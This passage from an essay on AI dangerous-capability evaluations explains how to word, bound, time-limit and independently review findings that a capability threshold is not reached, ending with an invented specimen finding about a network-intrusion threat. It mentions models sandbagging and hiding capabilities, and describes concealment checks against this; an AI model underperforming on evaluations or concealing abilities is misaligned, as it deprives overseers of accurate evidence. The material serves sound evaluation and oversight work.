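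Wide margins have drawbacks. Anthropic temporarily widened the range of requests that Opus 5.5's cybersecurity safeguards block, knowing that this would stop some harmless ones. OpenAI admitted that its restrictions on GPT-6.2 hampered legitimate research into software flaws. Too much caution can also make people less safe if defenders lose a tool that attackers can get elsewhere.

### When the finding should expire

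An expiry date sets how long the issuer is willing to vouch for the premise that the missing part will stay missing. If a measured ability doubles every D months, and the dangerous level is R times the present one, the time left is

D × log₂(R)

Suppose a threat requires cyber tasks four times as long as today's models can complete. Models would reach that length after two doublings. AISI first estimated that the length doubled about every eight months, which would put the threat about 16 months away. It later revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, which would put the threat about nine months away. Newer models, including Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then did better than either trend predicted. An issuer who had set the finding to expire after 16 months would have kept relying on it long after the evidence stopped supporting it.

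Even nine months may be too long, because the length of task a model can complete depends on how often it has to succeed. Suppose a model completes two-hour tasks half the time, and its odds of success halve each time the task length doubles. It would then complete eight-hour tasks one time in five, and an attacker with ten independent tries would have an 89 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. The fourfold gap between two and eight hours would give little protection against that attacker. Issuers should measure the gap at the success rate that would be dangerous.

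The trend of ability doubling every few months describes successive models, so it applies most directly to findings about a developer's next model or about all models on the market. A finding about a released model becomes outdated because people build better scaffolds for it and combine it with newer models. In its 2025 tests, AISI found that models with published weights were six to ten months behind the leading ones in cybersecurity, and the gap has since narrowed. A finding that depends on attackers having no capable model without safeguards may need to be rechecked within months.

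An expiry date limits how long a finding can stand after a change that nobody notices. Issuers should also list the events that would make them retest sooner. Before the 1973 war, Israel's intelligence analysts had no such list to make them reassess their view when Sadat decided to fight without the bombers he had wanted.

| Event | Why it calls for a new test |
|---|---|
| The developer trains the model further or lets it compute for longer | The model may be more capable |
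| The developer adds tools, memory or permissions | They may supply the missing part |
| Researchers publish a better scaffold or elicitation method | The original test may have been too weak |
| Another company releases a model with the missing skill | An attacker may combine the two |
| Somebody steals or publishes the weights | Attackers can retrain the model |
| A similar model succeeds at the task, in a test or a real incident | The task may be easier than evaluators thought |
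| Evaluators find a fault in the test or catch a related model sandbagging | The failures are weaker evidence |
| The issuer rewords the threshold | The finding may no longer apply to it |

The Frontier Model Forum adds that a new kind of ability, such as operating a computer or reasoning for longer, may need its own assessment even if the model scores lower on standard tests. It also recommends making someone clearly accountable for acting on results. That person could also watch for these events.

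### Who checks the finding

Developers who judge their own products benefit from finding that a dangerous capability is absent. Bova and colleagues identify competition between developers as one reason a crossed threshold is detected late. In November 2026 Axios reported that anonymous employees at Anthropic and OpenAI feared their leaders would put profit before safety, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too Dangerous*. OpenAI replied that its new safety requirements could slow releases, and Anthropic replied that it might hold back even if that hurt the company. OpenAI had already delayed parts of Astra's development and release that summer despite commercial pressure.

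Pressure is most dangerous when the tests no longer give clear results. *When the evaluator becomes the evaluated*, a critique of Anthropic's assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, argues that the model had become too capable for the tests meant to rule out dangerous autonomy. The verdict then rested mainly on general impressions and a survey of 16 Anthropic employees. They probably knew better than any outsider whether the model could do their work, but their employer wanted to release it. The Frontier Model Forum recommends keeping the people who assess a model separate from those who develop it.

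Outside evaluators help, but readers need to know what they were asked to check. Anthropic reported that external testing of Opus 5.5 agreed with its finding on AI research. METR (2026) had ten business days of access, used five tasks, and said it was not trying to verify compliance with any of Anthropic's thresholds. METR was unpaid and drafted its own summary, which Anthropic could review and edit before METR approved the final text. The result is useful independent evidence about the model, but it does not independently establish whether the model crossed the threshold. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly includes tests by AISI and Apollo Research under alignment, which concerns what the model tends to do more than what it can do.

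In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) propose that regulators require developers to publish and justify the assumptions behind their evaluations, and that outside experts review those assumptions. They would include that the developer considered every relevant threat, that a model that fails the proxy would also fail the real task, and that the tests drew out the model's full ability. Developers who predict that future models will be safe would also have to justify assuming that warning signs appear well before the danger does, which an expiry date assumes too.

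Barnett and Thiergart want development to stop if developers can't justify these assumptions. They also think that nobody can yet justify many of them, particularly for AI systems acting on their own, so their rule might stop a lot of work. People who reject the rule can still support requiring developers to publish the list, which takes little effort and gives reviewers specific assumptions to dispute. Anthropic already acknowledges in its *Risk Report* (2026) that its models might have stronger hidden capabilities than it believes, and that their abilities might change suddenly as they grow.

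Reviewers who disagree should be able to put their reasons in the finding itself. The State Department's intelligence bureau did this in 2002 when it disagreed about Iraq's aluminium tubes, but readers of the 1964 estimate on China never saw its expert's disagreement.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act, includes several of these measures. Signatories commit to building safety margins into their risk levels, to allow for weak elicitation and later improvements. They also commit to telling the EU's AI Office under what foreseeable conditions their case for release would no longer hold. They must bring in qualified outside evaluators unless the model is similar to one they have already shown to be safe, or they have searched and found nobody suitable. For their most capable models, they normally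 update their reports at least every six months. If the length of task that leading models can complete doubled every 4.7 months, it would grow about 2.4-fold in six months, so a finding with only a twofold margin could lapse between reports.

Companies sometimes word a judgement more carefully for investors than for the public. According to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, which relays a TechCrunch report, Anthropic stated in a filing for its stock-market listing that it had not identified any current model as exceeding its threshold for sharply accelerated AI progress. It added that it might reach the threshold soon, was still evaluating data, and had not always recognised such acceleration immediately in the past. These additions indicate the margin and the company's record of recognising acceleration, and a finding of "not reached" should include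 the same information.

### A specimen finding

The following finding concerns an invented model, Heron 2, and all its test results are invented.

| Item | Finding |
|---|---|
| Wording | Not reached, with moderate confidence. Issued 1 March 2027. |
| Threat | Taking full control of a mid-sized company's office network, starting from one employee's stolen password. |
| Actor | A person who can install software but has no hacking skill, with $20,000 for computing and three attempts before defenders lock the network. |
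| Threshold | A 10 per cent chance of success within three attempts, or about 3.5 per cent per attempt. |
| Premises | Full control requires administrator rights. Heron 2 cannot obtain them on networks like those tested. Nothing else within the actor's reach can. All this will hold until the finding expires. |
| Substitutes considered | Evaluators paired Heron 2 with the best available model that refuses nothing in three of every ten attempts. The finding does not cover people who buy an administrator's password or hire a hacker. |
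| Elicitation | Twelve weeks of one engineer's work, with refusals removed, standard hacking tools and fine-tuning on solved steps. The last six weeks raised the share of steps completed from 41 to 43 per cent. Nobody tried reinforcement learning on complete attacks. |
| Trials and bound | Ten attempts on each of 30 networks, with no success. Allowing for similarity between attempts on the same network (ρ = 0.2, estimated from other models on easier networks), these count as about 107 independent trials. The 95 per cent upper bound is 2.8 per cent per attempt, or 8 per cent over three. |
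| Concealment checks | Training on correct solutions from other networks raised Heron 2's share of completed steps by four points. It raised a trusted model's by five. Evaluators had agreed beforehand that a similar gain would clear Heron 2. |
| Margin | The longest tasks that Heron 2 completes even one time in 30 take an expert 2.5 hours. The attack would take 20, which is three doublings. One allows for missed elicitation and two for better scaffolds and partner models. |
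| Expiry | Two doublings would take about nine months at 4.7 months each. Because recent models have beaten that trend, the finding expires after four months, on 1 July 2027, or when a retest event occurs. The developer will then treat the threshold as reached unless it renews the finding. |
| Review | Two outside evaluators checked the finding. One dissents because she thinks the test networks are better protected than many real ones, and would write "cannot rule out". |

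A critic can test this finding by changing its numbers. If defenders allowed ten attempts instead of three, the upper bound on the attacker's chance of success would rise from 8 to 24 per cent. If ρ were above 0.28 instead of 0.2, the bound would pass 10 per cent even with three attempts. A developer who could not defend both the limit of three attempts and the ρ of 0.2 would have to write "cannot rule out".
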